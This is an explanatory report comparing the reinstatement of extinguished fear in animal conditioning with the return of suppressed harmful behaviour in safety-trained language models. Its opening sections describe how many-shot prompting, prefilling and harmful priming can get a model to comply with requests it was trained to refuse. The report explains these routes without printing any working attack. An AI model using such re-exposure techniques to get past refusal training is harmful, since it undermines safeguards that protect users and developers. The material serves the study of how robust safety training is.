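# Reinstatement of extinguished responses and the return of suppressed behaviour in language models through prompts

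## Conditioning, extinction and safety training: the background

Reinstatement is the return of an extinguished response after an animal is exposed again to the event that first taught it to respond, with no cue beforehand. For example, a rat that has learned to fear a tone followed by shocks can lose that fear when the shocks stop, then fear the tone again after a few shocks without it. Research on the effect goes back to Ivan Pavlov's work in the 1920s. Something that looks similar happens in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but a trained model may still comply when its prompt contains examples of harmful answers or the opening words of one.

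In both cases, when a suppressed behaviour returns after a reminder, it may have survived suppression, or the reminder may have wholly or partly retaught it. Clinicians care which is true because exposure therapy, a common treatment for anxiety disorders, relies on extinction. Developers care because a model that has lost a harmful behaviour can look the same in ordinary use as one that can still produce it.

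### Conditioning and extinction

In the standard demonstration of conditioning, a rat in a Skinner box, a chamber for conditioning experiments, hears a tone and then receives an electric shock, and it comes to freeze when it hears the tone (Anselme and Güntürkün, 2026, *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*). The shock is the unconditioned stimulus (US), an event that matters to the animal without any training. The tone is the conditioned stimulus (CS), which produces a response only because the experimenter paired it with the US. Freezing at the tone is the conditioned response. *Rethinking Extinction* (Dunsmoor, Niv and colleagues, 2015) also lists sweating, heart rate, pupil size and blood pressure as measures of the conditioned response, and when the US is food, the response may be salivation.

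In extinction, the experimenter keeps sounding the tone but leaves out the shock. The rat freezes less and less, and may stop altogether. The animal must experience the CS without the US, so the passage of time alone does not count as extinction. Todd, Vurbic and Bouton (2013), in *Behavioral and Neurobiological Mechanisms of Extinction in Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning*, distinguish Pavlovian extinction, where a signal is no longer followed by its reinforcer, from instrumental extinction, where a voluntary action such as pressing a lever no longer produces one. In counterconditioning, a related procedure, the experimenter follows the tone with a new and often opposite outcome, such as food, and a new response replaces the fear.

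During conditioning and extinction, animals learn about the place as well as the tone. Psychologists call the chamber and its background cues the "context". In work on language models, "context" means the text available to the model, so "surroundings" is a clearer term for the animal case.

Researchers have named four ways in which an extinguished response can come back. In spontaneous recovery, the response to the CS returns after time has passed. In renewal, it returns when the animal is tested outside the context where extinction took place, for instance back in the chamber where a rat first received shocks. In reinstatement, it returns after the animal has received the US alone. In rapid reacquisition, the animal relearns the response faster than it would learn a new one when the CS and US are paired again, although Bouton (2002) notes in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* that relearning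 can also be slow.

The animal gets the tone and the shock together again only in reacquisition. In the other three cases it learns nothing new about the tone leading to shock, so psychologists treat them as evidence that some of the original learning remained.

### How a language model comes to refuse

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

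In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer gradually adjusts the model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to each token that actually comes next in an enormous body of text. The text includes threats, frauds and dangerous instructions along with recipes and school essays. A pretrained model can therefore continue both harmful and harmless text, and the training procedure does not distinguish between them.

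Safety training is the later training that makes the model refuse or avoid harmful behaviour. Methods vary, but the developer generally adjusts the weights so that the model is likely to refuse a harmful request. *SoK*, a survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), describes a narrower method called rejection fine-tuning, in which the developer picks out material that the model should no longer discuss and trains it to answer questions on that material with replies such as "I don't know". Both methods make refusals more likely and other answers less likely by the same total amount, because the probabilities of all possible answers to a request add up to one.

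After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use, but the prompt varies. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers: the user's request, any instructions from the developer, and the earlier turns of the conversation. A prompt alone can change behaviour considerably. If it contains five English words, each with its French translation, and then a sixth English word, a capable model will usually supply the French, although nobody asked for a translation. This is in-context learning, in which examples in the prompt change the model's behaviour without changing its weights. Without the examples, the model answers as before.

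For a long time, the maximum prompt length limited how many examples a prompt could hold. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that this maximum was about 4,000 tokens (roughly a long essay) at the start of 2023 and a million or more (several novels) for some models a little over a year later.

### How unlikely is an answer?

Experiments on suppressed behaviour need a measure that still works when the behaviour rarely appears. Ren and colleagues write P(y | x) for the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x. The model builds an answer one token at a time, so this probability is the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the probability of the whole answer is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01.

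For longer answers such products become tiny, so researchers usually report the negative log-probability, −ln P(y | x), which is the natural logarithm of the probability with the minus sign dropped. A certain answer scores 0, an answer with a probability of one half scores about 0.7, one with a probability of 1 in 100 about 4.6, and one in a million about 13.8. Each increase of 2.3 means the answer is ten times less likely. The logarithm also turns the product into a sum, which shows how much each token adds to the improbability of the whole answer. In the three-token example, the tokens contribute 0.7, 1.6 and 2.3, which add up to 4.6.

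The standard loss in pretraining, which training tries to reduce, is the average negative log-probability of the next token. Gradient ascent, one of the methods that Ren and colleagues survey for making a model forget a text, instead increases the loss on that text.

The measure can detect behaviour that is too rare to show up reliably when counting answers. Suppose a safety-trained model would comply with a request once in a thousand tries. A tester who draws 100 answers will see no compliance about nine times in ten, and may conclude that the behaviour is gone. Someone who can read the model's probabilities will find a negative log-probability of about 6.9 for compliance, and can watch it fall as the prompt changes, long before a harmful answer appears.

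Language models turn scores into probabilities with a formula that gives every token a probability above zero, so even a model that never learned a behaviour assigns it a small probability. A nonzero probability is therefore not enough by itself to show earlier learning, and a very low one does not prove that the learning is gone.

### In-context re-exposure

This report uses "in-context re-exposure" for three ways of writing a prompt that are relevant to the comparison with reinstatement. Many-shot prompting places many examples of a behaviour, called "shots", in the prompt before the request. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer, which the model then continues. Priming with unrelated harmful examples places harmful material in the prompt that is unrelated to the subject of the request.

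Prefilling is the least familiar of these, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) contains a harmless example. The paper concerns unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model behave as though it had never seen certain data, in this case facts about invented authors. One question asked for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on a given date. In a second version, the researchers also wrote the start of the reply, a sentence that repeated these details and stopped just before the name, so the model had only the name left to produce. The supplied words drop out of the sum above, so if most of an answer's improbability lay in its opening, the rest may be quite likely. In the three-token example, supplying the first token leaves a probability of 0.2 × 0.1, or 1 in 50, which is a negative log-probability of about 3.9.

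### Removing a behaviour and suppressing it

Research on unlearning has the clearest vocabulary for the difference between a model that has lost something and one that does not show it. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish targeted removal, which takes away the effect of particular training data on the model, from targeted suppression, which keeps particular content out of the model's outputs. Researchers usually judge removal by comparison with a model retrained from scratch without the data in question. Nobody can find and delete an item in a model's weights like a row in a database, because training spreads what it extracts across the weights in a form that people cannot readily interpret.

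Ren and colleagues define the aim of unlearning as bringing p_u, the model's output probabilities after unlearning, as close as possible to p*, those of a model trained afresh without the data. The result of this comparison depends heavily on which prompts are used. Two models might agree on every plain question but differ once the prompt contains examples or the start of an answer, and in-context re-exposure reveals such differences. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) treats unlearning as a matter of degree. It distinguishes behavioural suppression, in which the outputs stop under standard prompts while the knowledge may persist, from a weakening of the knowledge inside the model, and both of these from true forgetting.

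Refusal is a form of suppression rather than removal, and Ren and colleagues classify rejection fine-tuning as suppression. In safety training this is partly deliberate. A model that declines to write a threatening letter should still be able to recognise one and explain the threat to its recipient, so developers have reason to leave the knowledge in place and change only how the model uses it. The word "removal" also suits behaviours less well than documents. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still produce something that resembles him, because generative models can produce combinations that were not in their training data. By the same reasoning, a model that had never tended to give harmful answers could give one if the examples in the prompt were enough to teach it.

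Psychologists draw a similar distinction for extinction, between erasure and new learning. Bouton argues that extinction is new learning, which leaves the first lesson intact and adds a second. The tone then resembles an ambiguous word. Just as "Fire!" means one thing in a cinema and another at a shooting range, the tone means "shock" or "no shock" depending on the surroundings. Dunsmoor and colleagues accept that this is the prevailing view but do not rule out partial erasure. They observe that erasure has no positive sign that an experimenter could look for, and that a response which returns weakly might reflect either a damaged memory or stronger inhibition of it. They also list three things an animal could come to believe during extinction: that the tone no longer predicts shock, that it predicts shock less reliably, or that it predicts shock as well as ever but something else is preventing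 the shock for now. Freezing would fade equally in all three cases, but the animal's later behaviour would differ.

The original memory could also survive extinction without a second memory forming. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, propose that animals store how often the cue came before the outcome, and use this to work out how often the outcome will follow the cue. They write about cues and rewards, but the same arithmetic applies to tones and shocks. Suppose a rat hears 100 tones and receives 10 shocks, each just after a tone. A tone preceded 100% of the shocks (the backward figure), but a shock followed only 10% of the tones (the forward figure). By Bayes' rule, the forward figure equals the backward figure multiplied by the rate of shocks and divided by the rate of tones. During extinction the rate of shocks drops to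 zero, so the forward figure does too, and the rat stops freezing. The backward figure stays the same, because the rat can revise it only when a shock occurs. On this account, a shock without a tone has two opposing effects. It raises the estimated rate of shocks, which should bring the fear back, and it lowers the share of shocks that a tone preceded, which should erode the memory.

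## How a shock alone brings fear back

The earliest experiments on this effect measured saliva rather than fear. *Conditioned Reflexes* (Pavlov, 1927) describes a dog that salivated at the sound of a metronome because food had regularly followed it. Pavlov then sounded the metronome repeatedly, for 30 seconds at a time, without giving food. On the last trial, the dog took 13 seconds to begin salivating and produced 3 drops. When he sounded it again 23 minutes later, the dog began after 5 seconds and produced 6 drops.

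Extinguished reflexes in Pavlov's dogs recovered on their own, some within minutes and others over hours. He could speed up the recovery by giving the dog the unconditioned stimulus behind the reflex, such as food or a little acid in the mouth, either alone or together with the extinguished signal. A single dose often restored the full response after light extinction, while deep extinction required several. Pavlov therefore used the ease of recovery to judge the depth of extinction. He thought extinction continued after the saliva had stopped, so two dogs that both produced no drops could still differ in how much it took to restore the response. The finding predates 1927, as the bibliography of Pavlov's laboratory lists a 1907 paper by M. M. Eliason on restoring extinguished reflexes with unconditioned stimuli.

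A disturbance could also bring a response back. After extinguishing one dog's response to the sight of meat powder, Pavlov's researchers put weak acid in its mouth. About five minutes later, once the acid had stopped producing saliva, the meat powder drew nearly the full response, which would otherwise have taken half an hour to an hour to recover. Some of Pavlov's staff disputed the result, and I. V. Zavadsky traced the disagreement to timing. In his experiments, the response returned strongly 40 seconds after the acid stopped producing saliva, but barely at all after seven minutes. A touch, a sound or a person entering the room had similar short-lived effects. Pavlov called this disinhibition. He described the effect of the original US as permanent, but could not explain the difference.

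These results make reinstatement harder to demonstrate than it looks. A response that returns straight after the US may be only disinhibition, and one that returns after a delay may be only the recovery that comes with time. A good experiment therefore leaves a delay between the US and the test, and includes comparison animals that wait just as long without the US.

Robert Rescorla and C. D. Heth studied the effect in 1975, this time with fear in rats, and called it "reinstatement". Rescorla and Cunningham (1977), in *The erasure of reinstated fear*, recount that giving the original shock again restored much of the fear that extinction had removed. The size of the effect did not detectably depend on whether the shocks came without warning, after another cue that the rat feared or after a neutral cue. Rescorla and Cunningham then looked for a way to undo reinstatement in three experiments,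 which also show how the effect works.

### Measuring fear by lever presses

Rescorla and Cunningham measured fear by changes in lever pressing rather than by freezing. They kept their rats hungry and trained them to press a lever for food pellets. A press produced a pellet at unpredictable times, once every two minutes on average, so the rats pressed fairly steadily. A frightened rat stops pressing, so the drop in pressing during a tone indicates how much the rat fears the tone.

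The suppression ratio measures this drop as A/(A + B), where A is the rate of pressing during the tone and B is the rate in an equally long period just before it. The ratio is 0 if the rat stops pressing during the tone, which means strong fear, and 0.5 if it presses as fast as before, which means little or no fear. If a rat presses 16 times in the two minutes before the tone and 4 times in the two minutes of the tone, its ratio is 4/(4 + 16) = 0.20.

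A lower ratio means more fear, but the scale is not linear. The rat's pressing during the tone, as a share of its pressing beforehand, equals the ratio divided by one minus the ratio. A ratio of 0.4 means that the rat kept up about two thirds of its pressing, 0.2 means a quarter and 0.1 means a ninth.

The ratio uses each rat as its own baseline, so it allows for some rats pressing faster than others. But it can miss a general fear of the chamber, which might slow pressing equally before and during the tone. Rescorla and Cunningham checked for this by comparing the groups' rates of pressing before the tone, and found no reliable differences.

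### From conditioning to the return of fear

Experiment 1 used 32 rats and two cues, a tone and a flashing light, each lasting two minutes. Over five daily conditioning sessions, each cue came on twice a day and ended in a half-second shock to the feet. Over the next six sessions Rescorla and Cunningham presented both cues without shocks, and the rats resumed most of their pressing. The researchers then divided the rats into four groups of eight that had reached similar levels of extinction.

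In the reinstatement session, every rat received four shocks, on average half an hour apart, and no tone. Half of the rats saw the light come on before each shock, and the other half got no warning. In the test the next day, the tone sounded twice without a shock. Two of the four groups also saw the light twice, without a shock, during the hour before the tones.

Fear of the tone returned in the rats that did not see the light on the test day. They suppressed their pressing substantially more during the first tone than they had at the end of extinction, and whether the light had signalled the shocks made no reliable difference. The effect had shrunk noticeably by the second tone, after a single two-minute tone without a shock had removed much of the restored fear. According to Rescorla and Cunningham, fear at the same level normally declines much more slowly during original extinction.

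The rats that had seen the light before the test showed little return of fear. Rescorla and Cunningham called this effect "erasure". After the reinstating shocks, presenting a different feared cue a few times without shock cancels most or all of the restored fear of the tone. Pavlov had described something similar in a dog with three signals for acid. Extinguishing the dog's response to a metronome also abolished its weaker response to a touch on the skin and reduced its stronger response to a buzzer.

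Every group in Experiment 1 received the reinstating shocks, so its results alone don't show how much of the recovery came from the shocks and how much from the overnight wait. Rescorla and Cunningham relied on earlier studies for that comparison until they added a group without the shocks in Experiment 3. The erasure groups also waited overnight and showed little recovery, which is some evidence that the wait had little effect, but the light might have cancelled recovery from either cause.

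### The light that stayed neutral

Experiment 2 tested whether any light would erase the fear or only a light the rat had learned to fear. It also gave the most important result for deciding whether a returning response is old or new.

Rescorla and Cunningham divided 24 rats into three groups. For two groups, the light ended in a shock eight times over two days. The third group saw the light 16 times over four days without shock. All the rats then learned to fear the tone through eight pairings with shock, and lost most of that fear after hearing it 16 times without shock. They then received four unsignalled shocks and were tested in the next session. In the first hour of the test, the third group and one of the two groups that feared the light saw it twice. The other group did not see it again. All three groups then heard the tone twice.

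The mean suppression ratios for the tone were as follows (lower means more fear):

| Before the tone test | End of extinction | First test tone | Second test tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No light | .44 | .18 | .34 |
| Feared light, no shock | .42 | .33 | .38 |
| Neutral light, no shock | .48 | .16 | .30 |

In rats that saw no light before the test, the suppression ratio fell from .44 to .18. These rats pressed about 22 times in the two minutes before the tone, so a typical rat would have gone from roughly 17 presses during the tone to about 5. In rats that saw the feared light, the ratio fell only from .42 to .33, or from about 16 presses to about 11. The neutral light gave no protection, which shows that erasure does not come from distraction or from just any extra event before the tone.

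The return of fear was also incomplete. The rats' ratios for the tone were around .09 at the end of conditioning, but after the reinstating shocks, the ratios of rats without a feared light fell only to between .16 and .18. The memory might have been damaged, or there might have been too few shocks.

In the group with the neutral light, Rescorla and Cunningham compared two cues in the same animals after the same four shocks. The ratio for the tone, which had once predicted shock, fell from .48 to .16. The ratio for the light, which had never predicted shock, was .40 before the tone training and .43 in the test, a slight change towards less fear. The shocks alone did not create fear of a neutral stimulus, as Rescorla and Heth had also found. If the shocks had made the rats jumpy, or taught them that any signal in the chamber was dangerous, the light should have stopped them pressing too.

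The light therefore served as a naive control, a comparison case without the original learning, which shows how much learning the re-exposure produces by itself. The test detected none. The return of fear to the tone must therefore have depended on something left over from the tone's earlier pairings with shock.

A neutral cue does not always stay neutral, however. *Reinstatement of fear to an extinguished conditioned stimulus* (2002), which measured freezing, found that reinstatement was specific to the extinguished cue. Yet rats that had met a stimulus in one place, and then received shocks there, froze when the experimenters presented it elsewhere. Shocks may sometimes create fear of a stimulus that never preceded a shock, because both occurred in the same place. Rescorla and Cunningham's light stayed neutral even though it had also appeared in the chamber where the shocks came, so the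 outcome seems to depend on the procedure, and each experiment on reinstatement needs its own naive control.

### How complete is erasure?

Experiment 3 began with 32 rats, but Rescorla and Cunningham removed seven that remained much more afraid of the tone than the rest after extinction. They divided the other 25 into three groups and put them through four two-day cycles. On the first day of each cycle, two groups received four lights that each ended in a shock, while the control group received none. On the second day, one of the shocked groups saw four lights without shocks, twice as many as in the earlier experiments, to make erasure as strong as possible. All the rats then heard two tones without shocks.

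On the first tone of the first cycle, the rats that received reinstating shocks but no eraser had a mean ratio of .13. The control rats, which received no reinstating shocks, scored .46, so the passage of time could not account for the return of fear. The rats that received both the shocks and the eraser scored .42, which was reliably different from .13 but not from .46. On this measure erasure was complete or nearly so, although a small remaining effect could easily go undetected in groups of eight or nine rats.

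The three groups differed less as the cycle was repeated, since the light and its shocks restored less fear each time. In a fifth cycle, Rescorla and Cunningham gave all the groups shocks and no eraser, and ended the last tone with a shock to begin reconditioning. The next day they presented the tone four more times, twice followed by a shock. They wanted to see how quickly each group would relearn the fear, since faster relearning suggests that more of the old association has survived.

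On the first tone of that day, the control rats scored .03, almost complete suppression after a single new pairing. Rats that had received the eraser scored .18. Rats that had repeatedly heard the tone while their fear was restored scored .37, so they had relearned the least. The tone's link to the shock had weakened more in rats that were afraid during the unshocked tones than in rats that were not.

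This result shows that an animal's behaviour is not a reliable measure of how much learning it has kept. The rats in the erasure group showed almost no fear of the tone in the first test, yet they later regained their fear faster than rats that had shown strong fear in the same test. Using fear in the first test to judge which group had kept more of its learning would have given the wrong answer.

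Repeated shocks may dull a rat's response to later ones, which would also slow relearning. Rescorla and Cunningham suggest this may be why the erasure group relearned more slowly than the control group. It is a weaker explanation for the difference between the two shocked groups, because they had received the same number of shocks.

### A weakened representation of the shock

Rescorla and Cunningham explain the results by proposing that the rat learns two things. It associates the tone with the shock, and it forms a representation of the shock itself, which every cue for shock shares. The rat shows fear only if both the association and the representation are strong enough.

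In their account, the tone keeps arousing the rat's representation of the shock during extinction, but no shock arrives. This weakens the association somewhat and also depresses the representation. A new shock restores the representation, whatever came before it, and the rat again fears the tone to the extent that the association has survived. Presenting a feared light without a shock then arouses the representation and depresses it again, which is erasure. The light can do this even though it was not used in training the tone. Similarly, one can ask whether harmful examples in a prompt affect how a language model responds to an unrelated request.

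Rescorla and Cunningham do not commit themselves to a formula, but a simple product illustrates the idea. Let V be the strength of the association, U the strength of the representation and V × U the amount of fear, with invented values for each:

| Stage | V | U | Fear (V × U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone after conditioning | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Tone after extinction | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Tone after new shocks | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
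| Tone after new shocks and a feared light | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Neutral light after new shocks | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.00 |

The neutral light stays at zero however strong the representation becomes, because the light has no association to express. Fear of the tone returns only in part, because extinction also lowered the tone's V. Fear then declines quickly between the first and second test tones because the first tone lowers U.

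To explain the relearning result in Experiment 3, we must also assume, as Rescorla and Cunningham suggest, that the association changes in proportion to the fear the animal currently shows. If each tone without a shock reduces V by a fifth of the current fear, then with the values above, V would fall by about 0.11 after new shocks but by only about 0.01 after an eraser. Fear during extinction would then speed up the loss of the association, as it seems to have done in the group that relearned least.

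The main rival explanation was that the shocks made the rats afraid of the chamber, and that this fear added to or amplified what remained of their fear of the tone. Rescorla and Cunningham give three reasons for doubting it:

- The rats did not press less before the tone, as they should have done if they feared the chamber.
- Signalling the shocks with a feared light should have reduced what the rats learned about the chamber, yet it did not reduce reinstatement.
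- An hour or more in the chamber without shocks did not remove the restored fear, while two short presentations of a feared light largely did.

They conceded that slower pressing might not be a very sensitive measure of fear of the chamber. Later experiments showed that reinstatement can depend heavily on where the animal is tested.

They also considered whether extinction of the light had spread to the tone because the rats confused the two cues. But rats that already feared the light learned to fear the tone no faster than the others. If extinction had spread, it should also have weakened the tone's association in Experiment 3, but the rats that received the eraser kept more of that association.

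Jeong and colleagues' account also predicts that a neutral light will stay neutral, because the light preceded none of the shocks and so has a backward figure of zero. Erasure is harder to explain with this account, because a light without a shock leaves the backward figures unchanged, and all the groups spent the hour before the tone without shocks, whether or not they saw the light.

The US-representation account also does not specify what the representation contains, or why one shock-free cue should depress it more than an hour without shocks. More shocks do not always increase fear. In *The effects of separate presentations of the US on conditioned suppression*, Randich and Rescorla (1981) studied a noise that they had paired with shock but never extinguished. Fear of the noise normally grew over time after those pairings, but light–shock pairings immediately before the test reduced that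 growth. New shocks should not have had this effect if they only strengthened a shared representation. The type of response also matters. In *Spontaneous Recovery But Not Reinstatement of the Extinguished Conditioned Eyeblink Response*, Thanellou and Green (2011) found that rats' extinguished eyeblinks returned with time but not after re-exposure to the US.

### Fear restored by another cue

In Rescorla and Cunningham's experiments, presenting a feared cue without a shock erased fear that had been restored. Halladay, Zelikowsky and colleagues (2012), in *Reinstatement of extinguished fear by an unextinguished conditional stimulus*, found that presenting a feared cue without a shock could also bring back extinguished fear.

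The researchers trained 32 rats to fear both a tone and a flashing light by pairing each cue with a shock eight times over two days, alternating the cues within each session. In a different chamber, they then presented one cue 60 times over two days without a shock, using the tone for some rats and the light for others. The rats' fear of that cue declined, while the other cue remained unextinguished.

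Four minutes after the last extinction trial, the groups of eight received different treatments. The researchers presented the unextinguished cue to one group eight times without a shock, and the group froze in response. A second group heard eight bursts of white noise, which it had not heard before. A third and a fourth stayed in the chamber without further cues. A day later, the researchers presented the extinguished cue to the first three groups. They presented the unextinguished cue to the fourth to show how much fear remained without extinction.

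Rats reminded with the unextinguished cue froze more at the extinguished cue than rats that heard the noise (p = 0.016) or received no further stimulus (p = 0.021). The latter two groups did not differ detectably (p = 0.913), so novelty alone was not enough to bring the fear back. The reminded rats did not differ reliably from the fourth group (p = 0.770), but with eight rats in each group, this does not establish that their fear had fully returned.

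Fear can therefore return without the shock. Halladay and colleagues connect their result with earlier reports that other unpleasant or arousing events can restore extinguished fear, including a loud noise in Rescorla and Heth's experiments, shocks of a different strength and injections of adrenaline. They suggest that the reminder works by activating a representation of how unpleasant the original shock was, rather than of its exact sensory details. They also suggest that this could affect patients. For example, a veteran treated for a fear of crowds with exposure therapy might become afraid of them again after hearing a helicopter, if the sound recalls the same trauma and wasn't covered in therapy.

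On Rescorla and Cunningham's account, however, the unextinguished cue should have weakened the representation of the shock, because no shock followed. In their 1978 experiment, a feared light did not restore fear of an extinguished tone, and it reduced that fear on the first test trial. Halladay and colleagues suggest two differences that might explain the conflicting results. Rescorla and Cunningham had trained the two cues on separate days, so each had less chance to become a reminder of the other. They had also presented the light just before the test, more than five days after extinction, while Halladay and colleagues gave the reminder minutes after extinction and waited a day before testing. The same event might lower fear for an hour and raise it by the next day, but Halladay and colleagues did not vary the delay, so their experiment cannot show whether it does.

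Their design also lacked a control like Rescorla and Cunningham's neutral light. The reminded rats did not freeze more in the chamber before the cues began, which is evidence against a general fear of the place. But no reminded group was tested on the final day with a cue that had never been paired with shock, so the reminder could have made the rats more likely to freeze at any signal.

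## Why reinstatement depends on where the animal is tested

From 1979 onwards, Mark Bouton and his colleagues found that where a rat receives the extra shocks often determines whether its fear returns. Rescorla and Cunningham had earlier doubted that fear of the chamber could explain reinstatement.

In these experiments, rats received the extra shocks after extinction, either in the chamber where they would be tested or in an irrelevant one. Bouton and Bolles (1979), Bouton and King (1983) and Bouton (1984) all found that shocks in an irrelevant chamber did not bring the fear back. The US-representation account does not predict this, because a shock should restore the representation wherever it happens.

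Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues conclude in their review *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction* (2006) that the rat associates the new shocks with the place, and that the danger of the place then brings back its fear of the cue. Fear of the chamber, measured separately, correlates with the strength of reinstatement. Reinstatement disappears if the rats spend a long time without further shocks in the chamber where they were shocked. Bouton and Bolles found this for fear, and Baker and colleagues (1991) found it for a voluntary action. Rescorla and Cunningham's rats were still afraid of the tone after an hour or more in the chamber, but they may not have spent long enough there.

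Reinstatement can also occur when the animal is tested somewhere other than where the shocks happened. In *Reinstatement of fear to an extinguished conditioned stimulus*, rats received shocks in the place of extinction and then froze when they heard the tone somewhere else. One explanation is that the rat associates the tone with the extinction place during extinction, then associates that place with shock when the new shocks occur there. When the tone sounds elsewhere, it reminds the rat of the extinction place, which in turn reminds it of shock. Consistent with this, further time in the extinction place without shocks reduced the effect. The finding that shocks in an irrelevant place do not cause reinstatement also comes largely from experiments that measured fear by lever pressing, so it may not hold for every kind of learned response.

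### Immediate and delayed tests

In the usual fear experiment, the rats return to their home cages after the shocks and spend at least a day there before the test. By then, the pain and arousal have had time to fade, so a return of fear must depend on something the rats learned and still remember. This could be fear of the chamber, which can last overnight and reappear when the rats go back in.

If the experimenter tests the animal while the US is still arriving, or within minutes of it, responding may return even if the animal has learned nothing new about the place. The animal may be generally aroused, as in Pavlov's disinhibition. The recent US may also serve as a cue. During conditioning, one shock usually followed another, so a rat that has just received a shock is in a similar situation. Likewise, a hungry rat that has stopped pressing a lever might start again when a free pellet drops,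 because pellets used to arrive when pressing worked.

Bouton and colleagues describe experiments in which Morris and colleagues (2005) extinguished rats' fear of a cue, shocked the rats in a second chamber, and later returned them to that chamber without shocks. They then presented the cue in a third chamber. The rats feared the cue if they had left the second chamber two minutes earlier, but not if they had left it 24 hours earlier. A recent visit to a safe chamber did not bring the fear back. Recent fear can therefore restore fear of an extinguished cue in a different place, at least for a short time.

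This brief effect could also become lasting. Rats that heard the extinguished cue soon after leaving the dangerous chamber were still afraid of it the next day. Rats that had first received propranolol, a drug that blocks some effects of adrenaline, did not show this lasting fear. Rats that received an injection of adrenaline instead of visiting the dangerous chamber, and then heard the cue, were also afraid of it later.

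### Two cues that produce equal fear

The simplest explanation of how fear of the chamber causes reinstatement is that it adds to fear of the tone. A rat that is slightly afraid of the tone and somewhat afraid of the chamber would be more afraid when it hears the tone in the chamber. Bouton's 1984 experiment tested this idea by comparing two cues that produced the same low level of fear. One had become frightening and then lost most of its effect through partial extinction, while the other had been paired with shock but never extinguished.

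The logic is easier to follow with invented numbers. Suppose each tone has a strength of 0.1, and new shocks give the chamber a strength of 0.3:

| Tone (invented values) | Fear before the shocks | Fear predicted by addition | Direction of Bouton's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly extinguished | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 | Fear rises |
| Weakly trained, never extinguished | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 | No detectable change |

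Bouton found that conditioning the chamber with shocks increased fear of an extinguished cue but not of a cue that had never undergone extinction. If fear of the chamber simply added to fear of the cue, both cues would have shown the same increase. The rats had responded similarly to the two cues before the shocks, so the difference must have come from the cues' histories.

Bouton's weakly trained cue is a stricter control than the neutral light in Rescorla and Cunningham's experiment. The neutral light showed that shocks did not create fear from nothing, but they might still have amplified existing fear. The weakly trained cue makes that explanation unlikely because it already evoked some fear that shocks could have amplified. Morris and colleagues found that a recent visit to a dangerous place affected fear of an extinguished cue, but not of a cue that rats had never learned to fear or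 one that had been conditioned but not extinguished. However, fear of a strongly conditioned cue may already be too high to increase much, so Bouton's comparison is easier to interpret because he matched the fear levels of the two cues.

### Adding up associations

The Rescorla–Wagner model (1972) is the standard mathematical version of the addition account. Each cue has an associative strength V, which can be positive or negative, and the animal's expectation of shock is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

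ΔV = r × (S − ΣV),

where r is a learning rate, S is 1 if a shock occurred and 0 if it did not, and ΣV is the summed expectation. The animal learns from the difference between what it expected and what happened, and learns nothing when the two are equal.

*The computational nature of memory modification* describes the usual objection to this model, that it treats extinction as unlearning. If the tone is the only cue, repeated tones without shock reduce its strength to zero, so nothing is left to return. Defenders reply that this result depends on leaving out the surroundings, which the original theory included.

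Suppose a tone has a strength of 0.8 after conditioning, and extinction takes place in a new chamber with a strength of 0. On the first trial, the rat expects 0.8 and receives no shock, so with a learning rate of 0.1, the tone and the chamber each lose 0.08. They keep losing equal amounts until their sum reaches zero, with the tone at 0.4 and the chamber at −0.4. The chamber now signals safety, and it has protected half of the tone's original strength. In a third chamber with no safety signal, the tone would produce fear of 0.4, which is renewal. If shocks in the extinction chamber raise its strength from −0.4 to 0, the tone will produce fear of 0.4 there too, which is reinstatement. Shocks in an irrelevant chamber leave the extinction chamber at −0.4, so the tone still produces no fear there.

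With the surroundings included, the model explains why the location of the shocks matters, but it does not explain Bouton's matched control. Suppose the partly extinguished tone has a strength of 0.5 in a chamber of −0.4, and the weakly trained tone has a strength of 0.1 in a chamber of 0. Fear is then 0.1 in both cases, and raising the strength of either chamber by 0.3 raises fear to 0.4. The same shocks could raise the two chambers by somewhat different amounts, because they would surprise the rats to different degrees, but the model still predicts that fear of the weakly trained tone will increase, and Bouton found no increase.

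Two further findings count against simple addition. First, researchers have observed renewal when they could detect neither a safety signal in the extinction chamber nor danger in the conditioning chamber, although other experiments have found that extinction makes the surroundings inhibitory. Second, fear can return when researchers extinguish one cue in chamber A and another in chamber B, then test each cue in the other chamber. Extinction took place in both chambers, so a general safety signal should reduce fear in either one.

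Defenders of the model account for the swapped cues by giving each combination of cue and place its own strength. But the model then predicts that extinction will go faster after a change of place, and the evidence for that is mixed. The added strengths also do not obviously explain the matched control, because shocks without the tone teach the rat nothing about the combination of tone and chamber.

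The basic equation needs another addition to explain spontaneous recovery, because nothing in it changes while a rat sits in its home cage. One proposal is that negative strengths fade with time but positive ones do not. An experiment gives this some independent support. A cue that signalled safety reduced fear less after 35 days than after one day, while the cue that signalled danger was as frightening as before.

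The model's predictions about better methods of extinction have had mixed success. If two extinguished cues each retain a strength of 0.4 and the chamber has −0.4, presenting the cues together produces an expectation of 0.4. No shock follows, so both cues should lose more strength. Rescorla found that this procedure, called deepened extinction, reduced spontaneous recovery in rats. Brudan, Eisenbarth and Glautier (2025), in *Super and deepened-extinction in human predictive learning*, found no evidence that it reduced recovery in people. A related procedure with combined cues produced more recovery than ordinary extinction.

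McConnell and Miller (2014), in *Associative accounts of recovery-from-extinction effects*, assessed seven other associative theories, including the Rescorla–Wagner model, two theories based on attention and one based on combinations of cues. They suggested changes to help each model explain the effects it originally could not.

### Retrieving one of two meanings

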